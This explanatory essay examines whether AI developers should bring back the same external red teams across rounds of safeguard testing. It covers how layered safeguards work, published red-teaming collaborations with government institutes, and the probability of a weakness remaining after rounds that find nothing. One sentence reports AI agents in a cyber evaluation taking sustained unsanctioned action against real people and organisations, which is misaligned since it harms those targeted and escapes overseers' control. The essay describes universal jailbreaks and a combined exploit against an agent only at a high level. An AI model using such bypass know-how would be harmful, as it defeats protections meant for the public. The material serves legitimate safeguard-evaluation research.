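# Using the same external red teams across several rounds of safeguard testing

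## External red teams and the safeguards they test

An external red team is a group of outsiders that an AI developer brings in to try to get past the safeguards on its models. A safeguard is any measure that stops users from getting harmful help from a model, such as help making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. The testers look for bypasses (demonstrated ways past a safeguard), and the developer fixes what they find, then often asks the same testers back when the next version is ready.

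In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model up to then, after four private red-teaming organisations had attacked its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, the work built on longstanding relationships across several launches. The four organisations found no jailbreak (one or more prompts that get a model to drop its restrictions) serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. Anyone deciding on a release would want to know whether this was because the safeguards are very good, or because teams who knew OpenAI's safeguards well had tried every attack they knew and someone with other habits would have got through.

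### The layers

Developers first train the model to decline harmful requests, including disguised ones. They also run classifiers, programs that check the conversation as it happens. OpenAI says that on Astra, a fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biological and chemical risks or on cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model sorts the answer into a category of threat and blocks it if the risk is too high. For higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the main model's internal activity and can hold back the text while a separate check examines it. OpenAI may also send accounts that cross a risk threshold to automated and sometimes human review, and may restrict or ban them. Vetted researchers and security defenders can apply for looser settings.

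Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a similar arrangement with some additions. It pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks (single methods that get a model to answer almost any prohibited request in a domain), and it hires contractors to watch public forums and black markets for signs that one is circulating. These additions would count as maintenance safeguards, which are meant to keep the other layers effective over time, under *Principles for safeguard evaluation* from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models.

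A bypass is hard to interpret without knowing which of these layers the tester faced. Someone who tests the bare model can show that its refusals fail, but not whether the classifiers would have caught the answer. Someone with a special testing account may get past both refusals and classifiers, but with an attack so conspicuous that an ordinary user would have been banned before finishing it.

### One round from start to finish

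A round is one bounded period of testing on a stated version of the safeguards, and it begins with deciding what to test. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI staff generally make the first choice of areas, because they have seen the early results and know what the new model should be able to do. Ideally each area comes with questions about what the risk is, who could be harmed and who could cause the harm. The external testers may then widen or sharpen the list. The developer therefore has a large say in what testers will find before they make their first attempt. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, OpenAI even supplied the malicious requests on which the institute's experts tried their attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber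 evaluation*.

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four stages at which outsiders can get access to a system: an early model with no safeguards, a model with some of them, a nearly finished system with safeguards both in the model and around it, and the released product. Only the released product is certain to have every safeguard switched on, including account enforcement, but by then the public can use it too.

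How far inside the testers can look is a separate matter. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, are mainly concerned with tests of what a model can do, but their scheme covers safeguards as well:

- Black-box access lets testers send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning.
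- Grey-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words or the verdicts of the safety classifiers, and may include permission to train the model further on the testers' own data.
- White-box access opens up the model's internals and the classifiers themselves. From what was public in January 2026, Charnock and colleagues concluded that no outside evaluator had yet tried it on a closed model.

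In practice, people use these terms loosely. OpenAI says Astra's four red-teaming organisations had grey-box access, and describes a testing interface that showed at which stage the safeguards had blocked a request. That is one item on the grey-box list, though probably the most useful one for attacking safeguards.

External red teams usually have little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. They add that evaluators given three weeks or less usually lack the time to design new methods or adapt old ones, so they rely on the tools they already have. This is a problem for returning testers, because the developer may well have already strengthened its safeguards against those tools.

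The attempts combine people and software. A tester tries an approach, watches what the safeguards block, adjusts, and may hand a promising attack to a program that generates variations. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK institute's experts needed only six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the set.

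Someone then has to decide how serious each bypass is. For Astra, graders first measured how much of the behaviour prohibited by OpenAI's policies an attack unlocked. They then measured how much of the model's ability remained, because a jailbreak can make a model comply but also make it less capable. A round is empty if the testers report no serious bypass, and for Astra, OpenAI set the threshold for "serious". The round could therefore have counted as empty even if the four organisations had found many partial bypasses.

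OpenAI's testers typically report the prompts and answers, a category, a risk level and their reasons for choosing that level. Astra's testers were also instructed to submit whole attack trajectories so that OpenAI could reproduce them. For GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, OpenAI describes a cycle of reproducing each reported jailbreak, mitigating it and testing again.

The last step, retesting the repaired system, is the easiest to miss. After the six-hour jailbreak, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying how effective the final version was. The public therefore knows that OpenAI responded to a serious weakness but has no outside check on whether the response worked. Even a completed retest can be narrow. A regression test replays known attacks to check that earlier repairs still work, while a fuller retest lets people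 look for new ways to attack the repaired system. OpenAI ran regression tests on Astra and found no material regressions.

### Who the testers are

Government institutes get some of the deepest access on record. *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI supplied non-public tooling and details of the safeguards. The collaboration was voluntary and also involved the institute's American counterpart. The state pays for this work, and the British institute publishes findings under its own name, including the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, but it depends on the developers' goodwill for access.

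Specialist firms normally have the developer as their client and report their findings to it. The public learns of those findings through the developer's own documents. For Astra, the public account of what the four organisations found was a single sentence, in a passage that doesn't name the organisations.

Domain experts, such as virologists or lawyers, can recognize a dangerous answer but may not know how to get a model to produce one. OpenAI recruited 41 researchers and professionals in fields from chemistry to education to test GPT-4, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, a collection of cases from an association of AI developers. In 2023 Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months with biosecurity experts, and taught them how to jailbreak its models. Experts who learned their attacks from the developer are unlikely to show it a new one, but they may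 well get answers from the model that the developer didn't expect. Such experts often have research or business interests, and Ahmad and colleagues worry that early access to a model gives them an unfair advantage there, which is also a reason for them to want to be invited back.

Developers pay bounty participants only for results. Participants generally work with something close to the ordinary product, and the programme's rules determine what they may publish. Those who find nothing usually leave no record of how hard they tried.

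None of these arrangements makes a tester fully independent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the structural independence of outside assessors as an unresolved problem. It points out that risk management standards call for independent review in general terms but offer little guidance on how to secure it, while frontier evaluations are costly and often depend on privileged access. Only the developer can grant that access. Non-disclosure agreements, which Charnock and colleagues recommend to protect trade secrets and security details, can also limit what a tester may say in public about a bad result.

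### Why one round is never enough

A new model has abilities that the old safeguards never had to contain. A repaired safeguard is effectively a new one, and the repair may have opened a gap elsewhere. Attackers also keep working after release. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers who had finished testing before then did not know how well their safeguards would withstand it.

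Red teaming involved repeated rounds from early on. Microsoft ran two, mostly with its own staff, on GPT-4 and Bing Chat, the product it built on the model. In the first, more than 20 specialists probed the raw model with open-ended instructions. In the second, more than 50 attacked the application with its safeguards in place, in weekly sprints. The Frontier Model Forum describes the second round as more targeted because the testers had a list of risks from the first, and reports that they still found new risks. That is encouraging, but an earlier list influences where testers look as well as speeding up their search, and this influence is presumably stronger when the same people return.

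### Repairs and assurance

A developer can want a round of testing both to find weaknesses to repair and to provide assurance, meaning grounds for believing that few serious weaknesses remain. Ahmad and colleagues give four goals for external red teaming. Discovering new risks and stress testing safeguards mostly serve repair, and using specialist knowledge serves both purposes. The fourth goal, independent assessment, serves assurance, and they value it because it reduces real or perceived conflicts of interest.

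If OpenAI can reproduce a bypass, it hardly matters for repairs who found it or how friendly they are with the developer. Assurance depends on red teams failing to find bypasses, and how much that failure shows depends on how good the search was. The GPT-5.5 round was an excellent source of repairs but gave little assurance about the final safeguards. The four organisations that tested Astra found nothing that met the bar, so most of the value of their work has to lie in assurance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) does use the work that way, citing internal and external jailbreak testing among the grounds for calling Astra significantly more robust than its predecessor.

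Red teaming can provide only modest assurance. OpenAI says that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built on deep learning, and that it aims to make finding them take a lot of time and work. The UK AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, although the effort needed has risen steeply for some models. A round that finds no vulnerabilities is therefore best treated as evidence of how much work a bypass would take, so it matters whose work that estimate is based on.

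### What returning testers can lose

Novelty is a team's ability to find new kinds of weakness. A team has lost it when it reports only variations on its earlier attacks. This loss is fairly easy to notice, at least while the team is still submitting reports.

Independence of error is harder to see. A team has it if missing a weakness in one round makes the team no more likely to miss the same weakness in the next. Without it, a second round that finds nothing may add little to the first. A team whose findings stay novel can still lack independence of error, which depends on what the team overlooks. Such a team might produce inventive new attacks on a classifier every year without ever examining the part of the system with the worst weakness.

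A red team has independence of interest when it can report bad news without harming its own prospects. A firm that hopes for another contract has less of this independence than a firm that does not care about one, and an academic who wants early access to the next model also has less. Independence of interest does not depend on skill. A government team with no contract to lose can be stuck in its habits, and a new firm with many ideas can be very eager to please its first big client.

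The advice to "rotate the testers" is incomplete because rotation, the planned replacement of testers between rounds, can mean changing the people, the organisation or the method. New people inside the same firm bring their own ideas but inherit its tools, notes and client. A new organisation doesn't inherit the tools and notes, but it works for the same developer and may be just as keen to be hired again. Changing the method can mean giving the same people an unfamiliar technique or replacing one attack program with another. OpenAI did something like this in its automated tests of Astra, where half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak sets came from an attack program it had not used to generate training data. A new method may well lead human testers to new findings, but it doesn't change who pays them.

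## What testers gain by coming back for another round

The main argument for asking a red team back is that new testers spend part of every round learning what returning testers already know. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), teams that have worked with the company through many launches know how it categorises threats, how its models and safeguards behave and how to refine an attack efficiently, so they are "not starting from scratch" with each new model. Many of them also build up attack techniques over time.

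Returning testers already know the setup, which helps them most when the round is short. Suppose a new team needs three working days to learn the testing interface, the policies it is supposed to make the model break, and how the developer will grade the results. In a five-day round, it has two days left for attacking, while a returning team has all five. In a 20-day round, the new team has 17 days left, so the returning team's head start matters little. The three-day figure is hypothetical, but some outside evaluators do get only about a week. Accounting researchers have a similar worry about auditors in their first year with a client.

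### The collaborations of 2025

On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published an account of their long-running work with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The accounts are among the most detailed public descriptions of testers returning to the same safeguards.

*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes work that began with consultations and grew into continuous testing. Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI several early versions of its constitutional classifiers, the programs it uses to spot and stop jailbreaks, and supplied newer ones as it improved them. The testers worked on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and were in touch with Anthropic daily during critical phases. They found weaknesses before and after release. One universal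 jailbreak led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped that jailbreak without removing the weakness behind it. Anthropic concludes that single evaluations have value, but sustained work lets outside teams get to know a system deeply and find more complex vulnerabilities.

Anthropic gives almost no dates for the findings, so it's hard to check that the complex ones came later. The two hints that they did are a fairly simple weakness in the early classifiers and an effective universal jailbreak that the testers had only recently produced with an automated attack system. Both fit Anthropic's claim, but they also fit a more ordinary explanation, that the early classifiers still had simple weaknesses to find and the later ones didn't.

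OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar loop. In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. UK AISI probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI tested it again. The two teams met about once a week through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

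UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI changed the product, its policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers. It also improved its monitors by measuring them against the universal jailbreaks UK AISI had found, though this doesn't show how well they would work against jailbreaks found by others. Testing the product end to end was especially useful because it exposed configuration flaws that let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. A tester who looked only at the model's answers could easily have missed these flaws.

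OpenAI reports that UK AISI considered the full system substantially stronger by the end of this period. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques, and the attempts triggered so many moderation flags that OpenAI would probably have caught and eventually banned an ordinary user making them. Only a team that had tested the system in May could make this comparison from its own experience.

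Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI understand the product's architecture before it attacked the released version. CAISI found two new security flaws but at first judged them useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. After more analysis, it combined the flaws with an attack on the AI agent itself, and this combined attack worked about half the time. In certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A team with only a week to test and report might well have stopped after reporting the two flaws as harmless.

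### What builds up between rounds

Returning testers have an advantage partly because they already know the particular system. An attack on a layered safeguard can fail at several points, and each kind of failure requires a different next step. OpenAI credits UK AISI with using insights into the system's design to create attacks. Testers who know the layers also waste less effort on the ones that already work well.

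Testers can also reuse their tools. The automated system that the government testers used against Anthropic's classifiers turned a less effective jailbreak into a universal one by improving it step by step. Software like this takes time to write and to adapt to a developer's testing interface, but a team that returns to the same interface can start running it on the first day.

Trust is slower to build, because the access and information that make testing efficient would be dangerous if misused. A developer needs to know its testers before providing either. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with certain guardrails removed, internal guidance on biological misuse and the written reasoning of the monitors that look for violations. It also switched off some protections, including account bans, so that UK AISI could examine components separately.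 Anthropic provided details of its safeguard architecture, documentation of known vulnerabilities and direct access to classifier scores.

The testers also need somewhere safe to use it, which is harder to set up than they might expect. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October it described security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained. A team setting up its first secure environment would still have all of this work to do.

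Returning testers are also well placed to check a repair. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a regression test for all jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, and such a test doesn't need the people who invented the attacks. But those people have a better idea of why their attacks worked, and can often tell whether the repair removed the underlying weakness or only blocked one route to it.

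GPT-5.6 illustrates the difference. In the first internal campaign, the best universal jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search found had a success rate of 10.0% on a benchmark of hacking tasks. After further repairs, the rate was 0%. OpenAI had also worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks that UK AISI reported, but it acknowledges that UK AISI expected more red teaming to find similar ones. UK AISI presumably based that forecast on its experience of the system.

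Finally, a returning tester can measure change. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran its BioTIER test on both GPT-5.6 Sol (the largest GPT-5.6 model) and Astra. The test checks whether safeguards refuse harmful biology requests and let harmless ones through. OpenAI reports that the share of harmful requests refused rose from 66.2% for Sol to 82.9% for Astra, while the share of harmless requests let through fell from 99% to 95.3%. If a different organisation had tested Astra with its own questions, nobody could have told whether a difference came from the safeguards or the questions.

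In this case, though, the comparison depends mostly on the test itself, which SecureBio could in principle hand to someone else. Comparisons of human effort depend more on who is testing. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, and that figure means little unless the experts were about equally skilled both times.

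### How much of this depends on coming back

The 2025 findings are believable because OpenAI had no obvious reason to falsely report that its own product could be taken over. But there is only poor evidence that the testers found these problems because they kept coming back.

Both accounts come from the companies whose safeguards the testers attacked. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, confirms the collaboration in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) and credits it with concrete security improvements, but refers readers to the companies' posts for details. The AI Security Institute does the same in its statement. So the four public statements contain only two accounts of what happened, and the developers chose which findings to include.

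Neither account compares returning testers with new ones. OpenAI may have been able to make a rough comparison, since it mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing of its biological safeguards across three campaigns. But it doesn't compare the findings of those campaigns with UK AISI's, or say which testers had worked on its safeguards before.

The worst problem is that the returning testers also had deeper access. UK AISI could read the monitors' reasoning and didn't have to worry about account bans. OpenAI says this made the red teaming more efficient and revealed some failures that malicious users would have found much harder to discover. A competent new team with the same access might also have submitted a dozen reports. Anthropic presents deep access and repeated testing as separate lessons, but the same testers had both, so its experience can't show how much each contributed.

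CAISI's exploit is also weaker evidence for returning testers than it looks. CAISI had been evaluating OpenAI's models for more than a year, but mostly for their capabilities. OpenAI describes AI agent security as a new area for the partnership, and the July work as a preliminary step into it. So although OpenAI knew CAISI well, its team was almost new to testing this product's security. The team succeeded with early access, experts in both cybersecurity and AI agents, and enough time to reconsider its first verdict. Newcomers could have all of these if OpenAI was willing to trust them.

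Much of what returning testers know can be written down. The documentation Anthropic gave the government testers is more or less a handover file, and a fresh team with the same file would recover much of its three lost days. Some knowledge is harder to pass on, such as a sense of which fixes look fragile, and neither company indicates how valuable that knowledge is.

Testers who are new to a developer's safeguards can still be experienced. In May 2026 UK AISI announced a collaboration with Microsoft that covers safeguard testing. If UK AISI had not worked on Microsoft's safeguards before, it would be a new tester there with at least a year's experience testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Comparing returning experts with first-time red-teamers therefore mostly measures expertise, not the benefit of returning.

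A fair test would take two equally skilled teams and give them the same access, documents and hours on the same version of the safeguards. The only difference would be that one team had tested an earlier version. A company that can arrange 5,000 hours of testing could arrange this test too.

### The rounds of 2026

UK AISI kept testing OpenAI's safeguards in 2026, and the published rounds cover cybersecurity rather than biology. CAISI is less visible, and for GPT-5.5 OpenAI names it only as an outside evaluator of the model's biological and cyber capabilities.

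OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) is the primary account of the six-hour jailbreak, and it reports that the attack also worked in multi-turn agentic tasks. A configuration problem prevented the retest, which is the sort of check that returning testers do best.

OpenAI reports that the launch configuration blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from separate external red-teaming campaigns against its cyber safeguards. But it doesn't report replaying UK AISI's jailbreak on that configuration, or a new attempt by the people who found it.

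OpenAI and UK AISI went through several more rounds for GPT-5.6, which came out in July. UK AISI again had extensive access, including the safety monitor's reasoning, the policies' exact wording and immediate feedback from the classifiers. According to OpenAI, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain in every round up to the launch. Some allowed long agentic tasks such as discovering vulnerabilities and developing exploits. UK AISI often needed only hours to develop the jailbreaks, and the jailbroken model appeared to keep its capabilities on public benchmarks.

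This is the best evidence that a team can keep finding successful attacks round after round, because UK AISI had by then been attacking OpenAI's safeguards for more than a year and was still getting through every time. It is much weaker evidence that the year of practice was necessary. If an experienced team can break a safeguard within hours, a good new team might have broken it within days, and OpenAI would have learned much the same thing slightly later. Familiarity should help more against strong safeguards, where easy attacks no longer work. But blind spots also do the most damage there, because a weakness the team overlooks may be one of the few left.

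The private firms are harder to assess. Four of them had access to GPT-5.6 from 3 June, tested it for more than a month, and could see about as much of the safeguards as UK AISI could. OpenAI says it mitigated all their findings before launch, but not how many there were or how serious they were. It also doesn't say whether these are the same four firms that later tested Astra and found no jailbreak that met its criteria.

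Meanwhile, OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits, and OpenAI put mitigations in place. The external firms' teams were experienced and knew the safeguards, but they found nothing that met the bar OpenAI had set for them. This doesn't prove that the teams had become less effective. The searches benefited from access to the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) and to internal safeguard policies, and OpenAI mentions neither when it describes what the firms could see. OpenAI may also have fixed those weaknesses before the firms got to them, or the jailbreaks may have fallen short of the bar set for the firms. Still, anyone who relies on the firms' familiarity with OpenAI's safeguards has to explain why the firms didn't find these jailbreaks.

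UK AISI might have helped to settle the matter, given its record on the previous two models. OpenAI's account of the jailbreak testing for Astra doesn't mention UK AISI, though such a round may still have taken place. UK AISI has published other tests of Astra. In one, covered in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. Both models had their safeguards disabled, so the result doesn't show how hard those safeguards are to get past.

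## What a discovered bypass and an empty round each show

A successful attack that the developer can repeat proves that the safeguard has a weakness, whoever the testers were. If a red team breaks nothing, the safeguard may have no serious weakness or the testers may have missed one, and their report would look the same either way.

Programmers have known about this asymmetry for decades. Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can reveal bugs but can never prove that none are left. He allowed exceptions, as *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out. If a program accepts only a few inputs, testers can try them all. Nobody can do that with a language model, which accepts any text a user types.

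Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no observation can establish that a system is secure, because that claim is about the future and has no end date. Herley used a six-character lowercase password at a big online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but by his argument someone could still guess it next week.

This argument only covers claims without a time limit. An empty round of 200 hours shows that the time-limited claim "A skilled team will break this safeguard within 200 hours" was false for one team. It provides only probabilistic evidence about whether other attackers would succeed in that time.

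### Checking that a bypass is real

A reported bypass is evidence of a weakness in the safeguards only if it really happened. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on using language models to probe systems for weaknesses, describes an automated test that reported a large number of successful jailbreaks. When people read the answers, they found that most were refusals, which the scoring program had counted as jailbreaks because they quoted the harmful phrase it was looking for.

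By the paper's estimate, simple scorers of this kind flag about 90% of real successes, but also about 30% of harmless answers. Suppose that one attempt in 100 works. Out of 10,000 attempts, the scorer flags 90 of the 100 real successes and 2,970 of the 9,900 failures, so only about 3% of the answers it flags are real successes. Replaying the attack doesn't help if the same scorer judges the replay, because the model will probably quote the phrase again. Someone has to read the answer or grade it in a different way.

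The grading standard also determines what a confirmed bypass proves. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports tests of a newer version of Anthropic's classifiers, in which red-teamers looked for universal jailbreaks that would get detailed answers to eight harmful questions. A language model graded each answer, which counted as a success if it earned at least half the score of a model without safeguards. An answer that earned 40% of that score would count as a failure, though it might still help someone. A developer can settle these details by examining the bypass, but an empty round produces no bypass to examine.

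### One empty round

What an empty round shows depends partly on what people believed beforehand. Let p be the chance, before the round, that the safeguards have a serious weakness. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the team finds such a weakness if there is one. All values of p and d below are illustrative.

Imagine 1,000 sets of safeguards, of which 600 have a serious weakness, so p is 0.6. A team with a d of 0.7 finds the weakness in 420 of them and misses it in 180. It also finds nothing in the 400 sound ones. That makes 580 empty rounds, and in 180 of them, or 31%, a serious weakness remains. The general formula is:

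chance that a weakness remains = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

A team with a d of 0.3 would miss the weakness in 420 cases and return 820 empty rounds in total. An empty round from this team would therefore only slightly lower the chance that the weakness exists, from 60% to 51%.

The same calculation is easier in odds. A probability of 0.6 means odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. An empty round multiplies those odds by the chance of a miss. For the better team this gives 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, or a probability of 31%, as before.

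The starting belief matters too. Given UK AISI's unbroken record of finding vulnerabilities, someone might reasonably start at 0.9. An empty round from the better team would then still leave a 73% chance of a serious weakness. If p is 1, no number of empty rounds will lower it. OpenAI concedes that every model probably has some universal jailbreak, so "a serious weakness" has to mean one that an attacker with a stated level of skill could find with a stated amount of work.

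Most of the argument, though, is about d. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no risks doesn't mean the risks are low, because bugs often escape detection, particularly when red teams have limited access or resources. It adds that results can depend heavily on who is on the team, what instructions the team gets, how many rounds of attacks it runs and what tools the model can use. So d is specific to a particular team in a particular round, and the team's reputation is not enough to establish it.

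*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) distinguishes weighing a single piece of evidence from combining several pieces in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. Each piece has to be weighed before the pieces can be combined. The weight of an empty round comes from d, so a safety case that cites the round without estimating d omits the most important number.

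A team's record can give a rough idea of how much its empty round shows. UK AISI had repeatedly bypassed GPT-5.6's safeguards, so an empty round from it on similar safeguards would have been strong evidence that they were hard to bypass. The public knows far less about what the four private organisations that tested Astra had found before, so it has little basis for judging their empty round.

### What a lost aircraft shows about d

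Search teams use the same formula to look for wrecks, and one such search shows how easily people can overestimate d. The searchers had to put a number on each failure, which AI developers rarely do in public.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. Two ships spent 31 days listening for the acoustic beacons on its flight recorders and heard nothing. Sonar searches in 2009 and 2010 also failed. French accident investigators then asked a group of analysts to work out where the wreck probably was, given these failed searches.

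In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) represented the possible crash sites as 75,000 points. After each failed search, they multiplied each point's probability by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the results to add up to 1.

The analysts had learned from experience that manufacturers and operators tend to be too optimistic about their equipment, so they gave the searches' listening sensors a detection probability of at most 0.9. They also estimated that each beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash. When the ships passed close enough, their chance of hearing at least one of the two beacons was 0.92 if the beacons survived or failed independently, but only 0.72 if they always survived or failed together. The analysts thought the second case more likely and settled on 0.77.

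In April 2011, after one week of renewed searching, the wreck turned up in an area that the listening ships had covered thoroughly. Both beacons had apparently failed. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) points out that nobody would have found it if the searchers had ruled out areas already searched.

Stone and colleagues also allowed for searches that fail for unknown reasons. Aircraft and ships searched for almost six days before finding any floating debris. The analysts thought such a delay so unlikely in a working search that they assigned a 0.7 chance that the search had been ineffective for most of that time. A red-team round can also be ineffective, for example if a faulty test account blocks attacks that would work on the real product. If there is a one in five chance that a round is ineffective, d, the team's chance of finding a weakness that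 exists, falls from 0.7 to 0.56, and the chance that a weakness remains after an empty round rises from 31% to 40%.

### Two empty rounds

The developer might leave the safeguards unchanged and ask the same team back, and the second round might also be empty. If the team's misses in the two rounds are independent, it misses a weakness twice with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the chance that a weakness remains falls from 31% to 12%.

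But independence is a strong assumption, because it means that a weakness the team overlooked in May is no harder for it to find in September than any other. The arithmetic changes quickly if misses repeat, and the next section covers the evidence that they do.

Suppose there are two equally common kinds of weakness, and in each round the team finds the first kind with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.45. On average it still finds 70%, so one empty round still leaves a 31% chance that a weakness remains. The team misses a weakness of the first kind in both rounds with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and one of the second kind with probability 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.3025. The average is 0.1525 instead of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the chance that a weakness remains after two empty rounds is 19%.

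The second round is worth less because 92% of the weaknesses that the team missed in the first are of the harder kind. The team's chance of finding a weakness that it has missed once is therefore about 49%, not 70%.

In the worst case, the team always finds the same 70% of weaknesses and can never find the other 30%. Further empty rounds then add nothing, and the chance stays at 31%. Nobody could tell these three teams apart after the first round, since they all have the same d.

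### Why uneven difficulty matters

The general result is short. Let m be the chance that a team misses a particular weakness, which varies from one weakness to the next. The chance that it misses a randomly chosen weakness once is the average of m. If its abilities don't change, the chance that it misses the same weakness twice is the average of m². The average of a set of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance (a measure of how much the values are spread out), so:

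chance of a double miss = (average miss rate)² + variance of the miss rate across weaknesses

For the team with two kinds of weakness, this gives 0.09 + 0.0625 = 0.1525. For the team with a permanent blind spot, it gives 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30. These inputs are made up, but a variance can't be negative whatever the inputs are. Anyone who assumes independence will therefore overrate a second empty round from the same team, unless all weaknesses are equally hard for that team to find.

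Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked this out for a different problem in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. Engineers hoped to make critical systems more reliable by having separate groups write versions of the same program, which would then vote on the answer. This works best if the versions fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee showed that the versions tend to fail on the same inputs even if the programmers never speak to each other, because some inputs are harder than others for everybody.

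They explain it with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If someone picks the condition at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26, not the 0.25 expected if they were independent. The gap is small here, but it can become very large when failures are rare. In one hypothetical case, five versions would be enough to get the failure rate below one in a billion if failures were independent, but Eckhardt and Lee's model required seventeen.

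Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that people develop by different methods. What is hard under one method may be easy under another, so it is theoretically possible for the versions to fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, then applied both results to finding faults in a single program, which is much closer to red teaming. For two different teams, the formula becomes:

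chance that both miss = product of their average miss rates + covariance of their miss rates

The covariance is positive if the two teams tend to find the same weaknesses hard to detect, zero if their difficulties are unrelated, and negative if one team is strong where the other is weak. Suppose a fresh team is as good on average as the first but has exactly the opposite strengths. The probability that both teams miss a weakness is then 0.0275, and after two empty rounds there is a 4% chance that a weakness remains.

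| Second round on unchanged safeguards | Chance that both rounds miss | Chance that a weakness remains |
|---|---|---|
| Same team, independent misses | 0.09 | 12% |
| Same team, easier and harder weaknesses | 0.1525 | 19% |
| Same team, permanent blind spot | 0.30 | 31% |
| Equally good team with opposite strengths | 0.0275 | 4% |

A fresh team is very unlikely to have exactly the opposite strengths to the first team, but it could realistically have difficulties unrelated to the first team's. Such a team would need a d of only about 0.49 to add as much as the returning team in the second row of the table, because that is the returning team's chance of finding something it has already missed. So such a team can be noticeably worse on average than the returning team and still be the better choice for the second round.

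Returning testers may have learned something between rounds, however. If experience raises the returning team's chance of finding the harder weaknesses from 0.45 to 0.60, two empty rounds leave a 14% chance instead of 19%. The fresh team would then need a d of about 0.63 to match it. Whether familiarity is more useful than a fresh view depends on how much the returning team learns.

Littlewood and colleagues had some data from a simulated railway signalling task. Researchers planted eight faults in each of two programs. They trained one group of computer science students to check the code and another to test how the program behaved, and used the results of 27 checkers and 36 testers. From the share of students who missed each fault, Littlewood and colleagues calculated what pairs of searches would leave behind:

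| | Two code checks | Two tests | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults left in program 1 | 23.5% | 28.2% | 19.9% |
| Faults left in program 2 | 25.3% | 32.9% | 17.9% |

In the second program, faults that were hard for checkers tended to be easier for testers, and the mixed pair did better than independence would predict. In the first, the two groups' difficulties overlapped slightly, but the mixed pair still came out ahead. These results were calculated from students' results, not observed in pairs at work. "Two code checks" means checks by two different students with the same training. One student checking the same program twice might well do worse, since people presumably repeat their own oversights more often than a classmate's.

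Using two different methods isn't always better than using the stronger one twice. When Littlewood and colleagues changed the assumed mix of faults so that testing became the stronger method, two tests did very slightly better than one test and one check, even though the two methods still had opposite strengths. A developer that replaces an excellent team with a poor one could easily lose more from the lower d than it gains from the lower covariance.

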